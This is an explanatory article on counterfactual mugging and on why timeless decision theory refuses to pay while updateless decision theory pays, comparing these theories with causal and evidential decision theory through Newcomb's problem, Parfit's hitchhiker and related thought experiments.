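# Timeless decision theory's refusal to pay in counterfactual mugging

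## What is counterfactual mugging?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. A being that can reliably predict your behaviour tosses a coin. You lose the toss, and the being asks you for $100. Had you won, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after losing. The question is whether you should pay. Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in March 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality.

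Counterfactual mugging became a test case for timeless decision theory, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had devised to do well when dealing with predictors. In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, Yudkowsky (2009) said he thought paying was right but had no general theory that recommends it.

### The offer

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) called the predictor Omega, a name Yudkowsky had already used for such a being. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. Paying would have no other effect. Omega explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000 if and only if you would have paid the $100 after tails. In the heads case, Omega could compute whether you would have paid without ever asking you.

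| | After tails | After heads | Expected gain before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| You would refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column comes from the standard way of ranking options, by expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it, and the expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome. Let a dollar count as one unit of utility. Before the toss, being a person who pays is worth

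0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and being a person who refuses is worth nothing, since no money moves on either side of the coin.

But Omega speaks to you after the toss. Normally a reasoner who learns something updates on it, which means replacing the earlier probabilities with probabilities conditional on what the reasoner has observed. Tails goes from 0.5 to 1 and heads from 0.5 to 0. Paying is now worth

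1 × (−$100) + 0 × $10,000 = −$100,

against $0 for refusing. Nobody disputes either sum. The disagreement is about which set of probabilities should govern what you do with the $100 in your pocket.

This conflict arises even if Omega sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability *p*, for payers and refusers alike. After heads, a payer then gets the prize with probability *p*, and a refuser gets it by mistake with probability 1 − *p*. Before the toss, the expected value of paying exceeds that of refusing by 5,000 × (2*p* − 1) − 50 dollars. This is positive whenever *p* is above 0.505, so Omega only has to predict slightly better than chance.

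The idea is a little older than Nesov's post. In a comment on it, a reader quotes the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who in 2007 described a puzzle by Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. In the puzzle, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day, and the god's generosity depends on how the traveller would have treated a beggar.

### The escapes Nesov closed

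Most people who meet the problem start looking for a way round it, and Nesov added several conditions to stop them.

You know that Omega is completely honest. A stranger who told you the same story in the street would be a con artist, and you could refuse him without any decision theory. Some commenters suggested that anyone who seems to be talking to Omega is more likely to have gone mad. Another replied that this may well be true but avoids the question, which is what you would do assuming you are sane.

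The offer is also made only once, and you will never see Omega again. If Omega came back every week, ordinary self-interest would be reason enough to pay, because paying today could earn you a good record, and a half chance at $10,000 next week is worth far more than $100. One commenter compared paying in that case to buying a financial instrument that gains value.

You also had no chance to precommit, that is, to bind yourself in advance to an act you might not want to perform when the time came. Nesov describes how someone with advance notice could have done this by signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if they turned Omega down. Refusing would then cost $1,000 and paying only $100, so they would pay, and Omega would know it. In the actual problem, you first hear of the game after the coin has landed.

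The last condition is that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in the overwhelming share of branches. Nesov adds it because, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in its own branch of reality. If such an event decided the toss, about half the branches would contain a version of you holding $10,000, and your $100 would buy something for people who exist. With a deterministic coin, "fair" can only mean that you had no reason beforehand to expect one side more than the other. Some commenters found this suspicious because Omega can foresee your decisions, and one of them pointed out that it requires an extra assumption, that Omega's decision to offer the bet doesn't depend on any foreknowledge of the coin. Otherwise Omega could choose only people who were bound to lose, and the expected gain of $4,950 would not be real.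 In Yudkowsky's version, which swaps the two sides of the coin and raises the sums to $1,000 and $1,000,000, Omega says that it fixed the terms before the flip.

Nesov's conditions do not mention the possibility that Omega predicts people by simulating them, in which case you might be the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study this idea for predictors in general, and it is easy to apply here. Suppose that after heads Omega runs one copy of you and shows it tails. When you see tails, you cannot tell whether you are the real person who lost the toss or the copy whose answer decides the prize. If you give each possibility a probability of one half, and care about the real person's money either way, paying is better by 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, which is $4,950 again. A commenter replied that prediction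 need not involve a copy, since Omega might only have to check which decision theory you follow. The puzzle remains difficult only if you are sure that you are the real person and that the toss you lost was real.

Nesov ended by asking whether giving up the $100 for "only counterfactual benefit" is an example of winning, but he did not argue for an answer. The word "winning" alludes to Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, which argues that "rational agents should WIN", meaning that people should judge a way of deciding by what its users end up with and not cling to any particular "ritual of cognition". That advice is hard to apply here because payers make more money when both sides of the coin are counted, but among people who have seen tails, every refuser is $100 better off than every payer.

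### Why the two standard theories refuse

Philosophers mostly argue about two theories of choice. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells you to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells you to choose the act that would be the best news, given what you already know. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the quantities to maximise as follows:

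- CDT: E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), Obs = obs]
- EDT: E[*U* | *D* = *d*, Obs = obs]

Here E is the expected value, *U* is utility, *D* is the decision, *d* is one of the available acts, and "Obs = obs" records what the agent has observed. The only difference is the "do", which means that you imagine setting the act to *d* from outside while everything the act does not cause stays as it was. Without the "do", the act counts as evidence, so it can raise or lower the probability of things it has no influence on.

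Newcomb's problem is the classic case in which EDT and CDT lead to different choices. The physicist William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. You may take an opaque box alone, or that box together with a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so you take one. Under CDT, the contents are already fixed, and taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 richer whatever they are, so you take both. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues for taking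 both in realistic versions of the case, and notes that 57 years of debate have brought no consensus.

EDT refuses to pay Omega, even though it considers what an act is evidence for and not just what it causes. A variant of Newcomb's problem shows why. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one if it foresees that you would take only that box on seeing it full. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, your choice gives you no evidence about the contents, because you can already see them. EDT therefore takes both boxes, as CDT does.

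Likewise, in counterfactual mugging, both CDT and EDT condition on the observation that the coin landed tails. Under CDT, the only effect of paying is losing $100. Under EDT, paying is still evidence that Omega would have rewarded you after heads, but heads now has probability zero, so that reward adds nothing to the expected value. Under both theories, paying has an expected value of −$100 and refusing has an expected value of $0.

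### Parfit's hitchhiker and binding yourself in advance

Another older puzzle also involves a request for payment. In Parfit's version, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), your car breaks down in a desert at midnight and the only other driver for miles stops. You promise a large reward if the driver takes you home, where your money is. But you never do what you believe will be worse for you, and you know that once home you would have nothing to gain by paying. You also cannot lie convincingly, so the driver can tell that you won't pay and leaves you there. LessWrong writers use a harsher version, given by Yudkowsky, in which you are dying of thirst, the driver is an expert reader of faces, and the price is $100 from a cash machine in town. A follower of CDT dies in the desert because the driver can see that they would not pay after reaching town.

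The hitchhiker who reaches town is in something like your position with Omega. The hitchhiker has already been rescued, just as your coin has already landed, so paying the $100 gains nothing further. But a hitchhiker who pays is alive because they are someone who pays, while someone who pays Omega after tails has received nothing and never will. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on counterfactual mugging, the problem differs from Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker because the benefit goes to another possible self, the one who saw heads, rather than to the person who decides.

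In all three cases, binding yourself beforehand would help, and CDT implies this. Signing Nesov's contract before Omega makes its prediction causes Omega to predict payment. Signing is worth $4,950 in expectation, so a follower of CDT would pay any smaller sum to sign. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) make the general point in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that CDT endorses paying for the opportunity to precommit but, if no commitment is in place when the observation arrives, endorses the act that the commitment would have ruled out.

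This agreement is not quite universal, because it depends on when Omega collects its evidence and which predictors you expect to meet. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem worked from your DNA at birth, CDT would recommend taking both boxes whenever you considered the problem after that. Similarly, a contract signed after Omega had finished studying you could not cause the $10,000, so CDT would treat it as a 50% chance of losing $100 for nothing. A commenter also imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If you will meet one of the two but don't know which, then with Nesov's amounts, committing to pay Omega is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about one in three.

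Neither complication applies to the case Nesov described, where Omega is standing in front of you and its terms are not in doubt. If you had known those terms before the toss and could have committed to paying early enough to affect the prediction, you should have done so. According to the wiki entry, people generally agree on this and disagree only about what you should do if you did not precommit.

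## Why does timeless decision theory refuse to pay?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem, and better than both CDT and EDT in Parfit's hitchhiker. In counterfactual mugging, all three give paying a value of −$100. Under TDT, you reconsider the facts that depend on your decision, even ones you have already seen, and leave all other facts as they are. The coin doesn't depend on your decision, so you leave its result as it is and count only the $100 you would lose by paying.

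### The rule

Yudkowsky set out the theory in two posts in August 2009. The first, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, tells you to choose "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". A computation here is a fully specified calculation, such as 678 × 987, and its logical output is the answer, which is the same on every machine that calculates it correctly. Yudkowsky treats a decision as the output of a calculation that starts from your beliefs and desires and ends in "pay" or "refuse", so anything that runs the same calculation reaches the same decision.

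Yudkowsky's 2010 paper *Timeless Decision Theory* argues for this with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to compute 678 × 987. You have inspected every transistor in both, and you know the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but not which. You give each number a 50% chance of appearing on each calculator. Yet you wouldn't pay ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if Mongolia shows the first number and Neptune the second.

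An ordinary causal graph gets this wrong. Causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed into a general method, are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. They imply that if neither of two events causes the other, and you know everything about their common causes, learning about one tells you nothing more about the other. On such a graph, the ticket would have a 25% chance of winning. Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the unknown answer to 678 × 987, with arrows to both screens. TDT adds a node of this kind for the output of your own decision, with arrows to your act and to anything that correctly predicts it.

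You then pick the action *A* that makes this sum largest:

Σ over *O* of Utility(*O*) × P(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe)

- *A* is one of the available actions, such as paying or refusing.
- *O* is a possible outcome, and Σ means that you add up the terms for all the outcomes.
- Utility(*O*) is the value you place on that outcome.
- "This computation" is the evaluation of this very formula. The formula therefore refers to itself, and Yudkowsky would write it using the logician Kurt Gödel's technique for self-reference.
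- □→ means "if this were so, that would follow". To work it out, you set the output node to *A* and follow the arrows forward.
- P(… | rest of universe) is the probability of that result, given what you know about everything else.

Under CDT you intervene on your physical act, which leaves a prediction made yesterday unchanged, whereas under TDT you intervene on the output that determines both the act and the prediction, so both change together.

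Yudkowsky's second post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), explains how to treat facts you already know. You recompute everything downstream of the output, meaning everything you can reach by following arrows from it, even if you have seen how it turned out. You draw no new conclusions about anything upstream. Without that restriction, an agent can contradict itself. Suppose it has worked out that action 7 is worth 7 and is now considering action 6, which it knows is worth 6. It reasons, "I always choose the best action, so if I chose action 6, action 6 would have to be worth at least 7."

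TDT lets you believe that your decision has causes, although Yudkowsky's word "surgery" can suggest that the decision is cut off from the history of the universe. You take the starting state of your computation as given, including your desires and the problem in front of you. Once you know that state, learning more about the past wouldn't help you predict your decision, and only the result of the calculation remains to be found. The coin stays at tails on either reading, so the distinction doesn't affect counterfactual mugging.

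### Three cases

The table assumes predictors that never err, and a hitchhiker who values survival at $1,000,000.

| | Recomputed for each choice | Kept as observed | Value of each choice | TDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The prediction and the opaque box's contents | The $1,000 in the transparent box | One box: $1,000,000. Both: $1,000 | One box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | The driver's prediction and the rescue | The breakdown in the desert | Pay: $999,900. Refuse: $0 | Pay |
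| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Omega's prediction | The coin | Pay: −$100. Refuse: $0 | Refuse |

In Newcomb's problem, your act and the prediction both depend on the output of the same calculation, so if you take only the opaque box, it is full. A follower of CDT replies that the box is already full or empty. The 2010 paper argues that this reply relies on imagining a world the agent could know to be impossible. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of you. If you think "even if I took only the opaque box, it would still be empty", you are imagining that you and the copy get different answers to the same calculation.

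The hitchhiker's case is stranger because the hitchhiker is already safe in town. CDT and EDT both take the rescue as given, so paying only loses $100. But the rescue happened because the driver foresaw the output of the hitchhiker's decision, so TDT recomputes whether it happens for each possible output. If the output had been "refuse", the driver would have left the hitchhiker in the desert. This holds even if the hitchhiker promised nothing and didn't know the driver was making a prediction.

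In counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction also lies downstream of your output, so Omega will have foreseen whether you pay. But the prediction affects the money you receive only if the coin landed heads, and no arrow runs from your output to the coin. The coin therefore belongs to "rest of universe", and you know it landed tails. With the coin fixed at tails, changing the prediction doesn't change what you receive, so paying yields −$100 and refusing yields $0, however accurate Omega is.

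It is odd that TDT leaves out the world in which the coin landed heads, since that world contains no contradiction and TDT already requires agents to consider worlds that do. A deterministic agent's computation has only one possible output, so every other choice it considers belongs to a logically impossible world. Yudkowsky accepts this in the 2010 paper because the agent doesn't yet know which of the worlds it considers are impossible.

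### Before and after the toss

The graph for counterfactual mugging has the same arrows before and after the toss. One node is the output of your decision about what to do if asked to pay after tails. It has arrows to Omega's prediction and to your act. The prediction, the act and the coin all have arrows to the money.

Before the toss, the coin node is at 50% heads and 50% tails, so setting the output to "pay" gives an expected $4,950 and setting it to "refuse" gives $0. If Omega asked for your answer before you knew the result, TDT would therefore have you agree to pay. Once you learn the result, the coin node is at 100% tails, and the same calculation gives −$100 for paying, so TDT has you refuse. The second graph looks wrong only when you compare it with the first, because TDT now rejects a payment it would have agreed to earlier.

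Refusing to pay counts against TDT by Yudkowsky's own standard. In his 2010 paper, he calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it wishes it had a different one. Someone who follows TDT and hears about Omega before the toss would rather become a person who pays, because that is worth $4,950 and staying as they are is worth $0.

Another of Yudkowsky's objections to CDT in the same paper also applies to TDT. He describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which a follower of CDT would pay not to learn whether the predictor moves first, and calls this "a terrible sign". Suppose that you must tell Omega whether you will hand over $100 if the coin is tails, and a friend offers to tell you the result before you answer. If you follow TDT, you should decline, because knowing the result would make you refuse to pay after tails. Omega would foresee the refusal, and an arrangement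 worth $4,950 would become worth nothing.

### What Yudkowsky admitted

Yudkowsky knew about the difficulty before he published the formula. His July 2009 post, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, raises the prize to $1,000,000 and swaps the sides of the coin. In it, he calls agreeing to pay the "only reflectively consistent answer", because an agent that expected to face many such problems would rewrite itself to give that answer. But he says he has no general theory that produces it.

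He says the obstacle is that he knows how the coin landed. By the time Omega asks, he already knows he won't get the million. He would like to decide as if he didn't know this, and then carry out that decision even though he does. But he has no formal way to make a choice in one state of knowledge depend on the choice he would make in another, using the probabilities events had before he learned their outcomes. He adds that he can easily argue for "yes" informally, but that this isn't the same as having an algorithm.

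In the post, Yudkowsky says only that he can't derive a "yes", not that TDT refuses. Still, the obstacle he describes is the one that produces −$100 in the formula he published the following month. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* says that some problems remain open for the theory and that Nesov and Wei Dai may have solved one of them, presumably counterfactual mugging, with updateless decision theory (UDT).

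Yudkowsky originally credited the problem to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. A correction in the post explains that Nesov had invented this formulation independently, and that Drescher's book has a related puzzle. In Drescher's puzzle, you can see into both boxes, and the second holds $1,000,000 only if Omega predicts that you would take that box alone whether it looked full or empty. Omega errs 1% of the time. The two problems are closely similar because someone who always takes only the second box finds it empty only when Omega has made an error, and their decision doesn't affect that error, just as it doesn't affect the coin.

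### Does the theory have to refuse?

Not everyone agreed that TDT gives a definite answer. In November 2010, a LessWrong user asked in *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* why nobody was using the refusal as a decisive argument for UDT, which pays. One reply was that TDT is "underspecified", that Nesov thought it could be set up by hand to pay, and that others were sceptical. Another was that it seemed counterintuitive for the passage of time to stop a *timeless* theory from winning. But TDT doesn't refuse because the coin toss is in the past. It recomputes the hitchhiker's rescue even though that is in the past too. If the coin were still in the air and you somehow knew for certain that it would land tails, TDT would still tell you to refuse.

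A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition*, said that a suitable hand-built graph can get a TDT agent to make any decision UDT would recommend, including paying Omega. The commenter added that this was beside the point, because TDT doesn't reach the answer "naturally" and someone has to add the extra dependence from outside. When another participant asked to see the graph, the reply was that it would show what the agent cares about, with the counterfactual world explicitly included, rather than what is real.

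With Nesov's amounts, such a graph could have a second money node for what you would have received after heads. Paying $100 now makes that node $10,000, and if you value the money in each branch at half weight, the total is again $4,950. The sceptic objected that this gets the result by changing what the agent values, which is "not interesting", and that the hard case is an agent who cares only about what happens in the real world.

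The sceptic seems right about this. Under EDT you would also pay if you cared about the heads branch in this way, since paying is evidence of what Omega would have done there. The defender replied that a sufficiently natural translation between the two theories would still tell us something about their relative power, but nobody in the discussion produced one.

They also disagreed about a related case. Omega tosses a coin and has you play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Your opponent is the version of you who would have seen the other side of the coin, and Omega supplies that version's move by predicting it. One commenter thought TDT would defect, for the same reason it doesn't pay Omega, but then withdrew the claim. Another had pointed out that your output affects the counterfactual player's move, which affects the prediction,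 which affects your real payoff. If that is right, TDT can take account of a self who never existed, as long as that self affects what actually happens to you. The commenter who had proposed the hand-built graph thought even this answer depended on someone drawing the graph to produce it.

LessWrong's wiki entry, *Counterfactual Mugging*, says that TDT's answer "seems undefined" and reports Yudkowsky as arguing that you should pay if Omega keeps coming back. The entry notes that CDT seems to recommend the same thing, so we can infer little from this about the one-off case. The July 2009 argument instead concerns the kind of agent you would make yourself into beforehand, and it doesn't depend on paying now to get better offers later.

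The 2010 paper does not settle the question, and none of its section headings names counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky mentions "specific problems that this manuscript does not solve" without identifying them, and the section on the decision procedure states the rule informally and defers the formal algorithm. The most similar problem the paper discusses is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where Yudkowsky says that any reflectively consistent theory would leave the $1,000 behind. TDT can do this because the million you see depends on your decision.

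One part of Yudkowsky's paper could be read as favouring payment. He imagines an agent called Gloria, who works out what lottery each type of decision-maker faces and then acts as the type with the best lottery. People who would pay Omega face a half chance of losing $100 and a half chance of gaining $10,000, so Gloria would pay if she treated the coin as random. Yudkowsky claims that TDT, given full knowledge, will match Gloria on "decision-determined" problems, where the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except its decisions. But his definition covers only decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point, which excludes counterfactual mugging because Omega never asks you for anything after heads. Taken literally, the definition also excludes Parfit's hitchhiker, since a person who would refuse to pay never reaches town, so it can't explain why TDT pays in that case but not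 in counterfactual mugging.

TDT is underspecified in that it has no general method for constructing the causal graph, as Yudkowsky concedes in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He adds that in philosophical puzzles the story usually supplies the graph. In Nesov's story, the coin has already landed and your decision doesn't influence it. Given that graph, the formula leads to refusal unless you remove the coin's result from "rest of universe", and the August 2009 posts contain no instruction for a TDT agent to do that.

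## How does updateless decision theory come to pay?

A follower of TDT keeps the $100 because the coin's result belongs to "rest of universe", where tails has a probability of one. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), you instead choose your response to seeing tails using the probabilities you held before you saw anything, so heads still has a probability of one half and paying has an expected value of $4,950.

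Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post from August 2009.

### A program that chooses its own output

Dai asks you to imagine that you are a program, S. You have your own source code and an input X, which holds everything you remember and have sensed. You have to return an output Y, and you choose it by asking what would follow if S returned Y when given X.

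Most directly, any program that runs S on X gets Y back. S's output also affects programs that never run S but contain something logically equivalent to it, such as a different routine that always gives the same answers. Dai then treats the physical universe as one more program, which at some point runs S. Since you may not know which program the universe is, S holds a list of candidate world-programs and a utility function over the ways they might run.

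McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of an output as

EU_X(Y) = Σ over *E* of M(X, Y, *E*) × U(*E*)

- *E* is one complete account of how all the world-programs run.
- U(*E*) is the value S places on that account.
- M(X, Y, *E*) is the probability that things would go as *E* describes if S returned Y on input X. Dai calls the source of these probabilities "mathematical intuition".

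S returns whichever Y has the highest total.

S never updates on X, although it can often ignore the worlds that updating would rule out. If a world-program never runs S on X, and nothing in it depends logically on what S would return for X, that program adds the same amount to the total for every Y, so S can leave it out of the comparison. In counterfactual mugging, however, the world where the coin lands heads depends on what you would do after tails, so S can't ignore it.

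Dai acknowledged two gaps in the design. Nobody had a systematic way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, which M requires, and nobody knew how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Neither gap matters much in counterfactual mugging, because the world-program is only a few lines long.

### The program for counterfactual mugging

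Here is Dai's program with the names changed and the sides of the coin swapped to match Nesov's version:

```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails" and S("tails") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "heads" and omega_predicts(S, "tails") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
```

S has received the input "tails". It wants to maximise half the final balance after tails plus half the final balance after heads. If Omega never errs, the comparison is:

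| Output of S on "tails" | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is $4,950, as it was before the toss. Nobody asks S for anything in the heads run, but that run includes Omega's prediction, which depends on what S returns for "tails".

Dai doesn't assume that Omega is perfect, or that it is equally accurate about payers and refusers. Paying only has to make a favourable prediction more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". Say Omega predicts payment with probability *a* if S pays and *b* if S refuses. The expected balances are then

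- Pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × ($100 + $10,000*a*) = $50 + $5,000*a*
- Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × ($100 + $10,000*b*) = $100 + $5,000*b*

Paying is better whenever *a* − *b* is more than 0.01, or one percentage point. It is therefore better even if Omega predicts payment for almost everyone, say 99% of payers and 97% of refusers.

### Learning without updating

Dai's second example shows that an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, S receives the list of colours so far and gives a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so a confident mistake lowers the score sharply. S aims to maximise its average score over all possible orders of the balls.

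Suppose the first ball is red, so the input is "red". S still counts every possible order, including those that begin with white. But its answer to "red" affects its score only in the orders that begin with red, and in four ninths of those the second ball is red too. So its best answer is 4/9, the same answer a reasoner who had updated would give. After two reds the best answer is 3/8, and in general it is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. In Dai's sample run the last red ball comes out on the seventh draw, and from then on S gives red a probability of zero.

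The two methods agree here because nothing that happens after a white ball depends on what S would have said after a red one. If a predictor gave out prizes after a white ball based on what S would have said after a red one, S might do better with a different answer, and it would then no longer look like an ordinary learner.

### The 2010 repair

In Dai's original version, S looks for the best output for the one input it has received. Dai had assumed that these separate outputs would form the best overall strategy, because S accounts for its copies reasoning as it does. In February 2010, Dai described an apparent counterexample. Two copies of S receive different inputs, "1" and "2", and they succeed only if one answers A and the other B. Each copy knows that the other reasons in the same way, but it can't work out from this which letter to pick.

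LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which you see how a coin landed and choose between $10 and $20. Someone also simulates what you would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and you get nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose you see heads, and you think there is a chance *r* that you would have chosen $20 after tails, whatever you choose now. Choosing $20 is worth $20 × *r* and choosing $10 is worth $10 × (1 − *r*), so you choose $10 if *r* is below one third. You would reason the same way and choose $10 after tails, so your low estimate of *r* would be correct.

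In the repaired version, UDT1.1, S chooses a policy, a complete rule for what to do after each possible observation. McAllister writes the value of a policy *f* as

EU(*f*) = Σ over *E* of M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

S finds the best policy *f* and returns the answer *f* prescribes for X. The money example has four policies. The two that give different answers for heads and tails earn nothing, "always $10" earns $10, and "always $20" earns $20, so S picks "always $20". In the game with letters, two policies are equally good. If the copies break ties the same way, they choose the same policy, and one copy answers A while the other answers B.

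Both versions of UDT pay Omega. You only decide after tails, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing a response to tails. But the repaired version shows more clearly how little the observation affects the choice. The formula for EU(*f*) doesn't contain X, so S could finish the calculation before Omega appeared and then look up the answer.

### What UDT has that TDT lacks

Soares and Fallenstein identify two ideas behind UDT. One is policy selection, which means choosing a policy and then acting on it. The other is logical counterfactuals, in which you imagine a different logical output and not just a different physical act. They credit logical counterfactuals to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. TDT uses logical counterfactuals but not policy selection.

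They use two blackmail stories to show why both ideas are needed. In the simpler one, a researcher who can read an AI's source code may release a virus. The virus will cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if fairly sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, because $100 million is less than $150 million. CDT with policy selection recommends a policy of refusing, because the researcher won't release the virus against an AI with that policy.

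In the harder story, the researcher has already copied the AI's original code, and the AI can then rewrite itself before the researcher decides. It should rewrite itself to refuse, since the researcher can work out from the old code that it would do so. But CDT with policy selection still recommends paying, because nothing the AI does now can causally affect a prediction that the researcher makes from the old code. Logical counterfactuals solve this, because the researcher is working through the same computation as the AI.

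TDT can handle both stories because the virus's release depends on the output of the AI's decision, and TDT recomputes the release, as it does the hitchhiker's rescue. The blackmail cases therefore don't distinguish TDT from UDT, whereas counterfactual mugging does.

Policy selection isn't enough to make an agent pay Omega either. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai tried out a different rule, under which an AI does whatever its creator would have put in a giant table of responses. A commenter asked what would happen if the creator followed CDT and Omega had made its prediction before the creator started work. The creator would reason that no entry in the table could cause Omega to pay out, and would write "refuse" next to "tails". Dai agreed that the AI would not pay.

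| | Chooses an act after updating | Chooses a policy without updating |
|---|---|---|
| Imagines a different physical act | CDT refuses | CDT with policy selection pays only if the choice can still cause Omega's prediction |
| Imagines a different logical output | TDT refuses | UDT pays |

EDT without updating can also lead to payment. According to LessWrong, an EDT agent who must commit before learning the result of the coin toss will agree to pay even if Omega has already studied them, because paying is evidence of a favourable prediction. The wiki presents the first version of UDT as EDT with the observation removed from the formula, and describes Dai's treatment of consequences as closer to EDT than to CDT. TDT, which uses a causal graph, is closer to CDT.

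Soares and Fallenstein argue that policy selection is better because it gives an agent more options. A policy selector can always choose to act as an updater would, which is usually the best policy, but an updater can't always do what a policy selector would. In the wiki's example, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Under CDT, she lets a theft go because revenge would only leave her worse off. Under UDT, she carries out the threat if people like Bob rarely steal from someone who would, since she will then seldom have to take revenge.

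Philosophers had considered choosing policies before Dai did. Soares and Fallenstein cite David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for making decisions this way, and Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who applied the idea in 2004 to a problem with infinitely many choices. They also cite a procedure similar to Dai's that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010, the year after Dai's post.

### Who came up with it

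Dai wrote the post because there seemed "little hope" that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon, and described it as combining ideas from the forum with a few of Dai's own. Yudkowsky's formula appeared later the same month. In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on finding what he called the key insight of TDT, that a decision's consequences are the consequences of a program having a certain output. Dai had reached it differently, from the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure exists. Dai wrote that if this is so, consequences can only be logical ones.

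Yudkowsky initially missed the part about updating. He commented that he still didn't know how to deal with counterfactual mugging and that it was outside the class of problems his theory covered. After Dai pointed out that S keeps its original probabilities whatever it sees, Yudkowsky blamed his oversight on lack of sleep and told Dai, "you may have solved one of the open problems I named".

Dai replied that credit for the solution "really belongs to Nesov", and claimed credit only for understanding it and making it easier to follow. Nesov had been discussing decisions without updating for months, and didn't think the idea was especially new, since it just applies ordinary expected utility to a whole strategy. Steve Rayhawk and Anna Salamon had noticed a similar rule about four months before Nesov posted his, but hadn't written it up properly, partly because it didn't explain how to reason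 about algorithms that refer to each other's outputs.

Nesov also said in the discussion that he had constructed counterfactual mugging specifically to show where not updating works well, so UDT's success in this problem is weak evidence for the theory. It is stronger evidence against TDT, because Yudkowsky had accepted that paying was the reflectively consistent answer before he saw Dai's algorithm.

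### The red room

Yudkowsky already considered paying the reflectively consistent answer, and Dai had found a simple algorithm that gives it. Yudkowsky therefore thought there might be an argument that forces people to accept UDT, but he called its apparent implications "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards".

In his example, you wake up in a red room if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and a googolplex of copies (a one followed by 10^100 zeros) wake up in green ones. You wake up and see red. If you think of yourself as a random pick from all the copies in your world, you should be almost certain that the coin landed tails, because seeing red was guaranteed after tails and extremely unlikely after heads.

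Under UDT you act as if tails had a probability of 50%. If you are in the red room and someone offers you a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, you choose the response to "red" that has the highest expected value under the original probabilities. If your policy is to buy, exactly one copy sees red and buys the ticket whichever way the coin lands. At a price of *c* dollars, buying is worth 0.5 × (1 − *c*) − 0.5 × *c*, or 0.5 − *c*, so you buy only if the ticket costs less than 50 cents. The copies in green rooms don't affect the calculation.

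Yudkowsky saw two ways to interpret this. One was to give up reasoning from the fact that you are a particular observer. The other was to accept the self-indication assumption, which says that your existence is evidence for worlds with more observers. Heads then becomes far more likely because it has so many copies, and seeing red cancels that increase, which leaves its probability at 50%. He said he couldn't yet see how to interpret the algorithm's behaviour in terms of beliefs at all.

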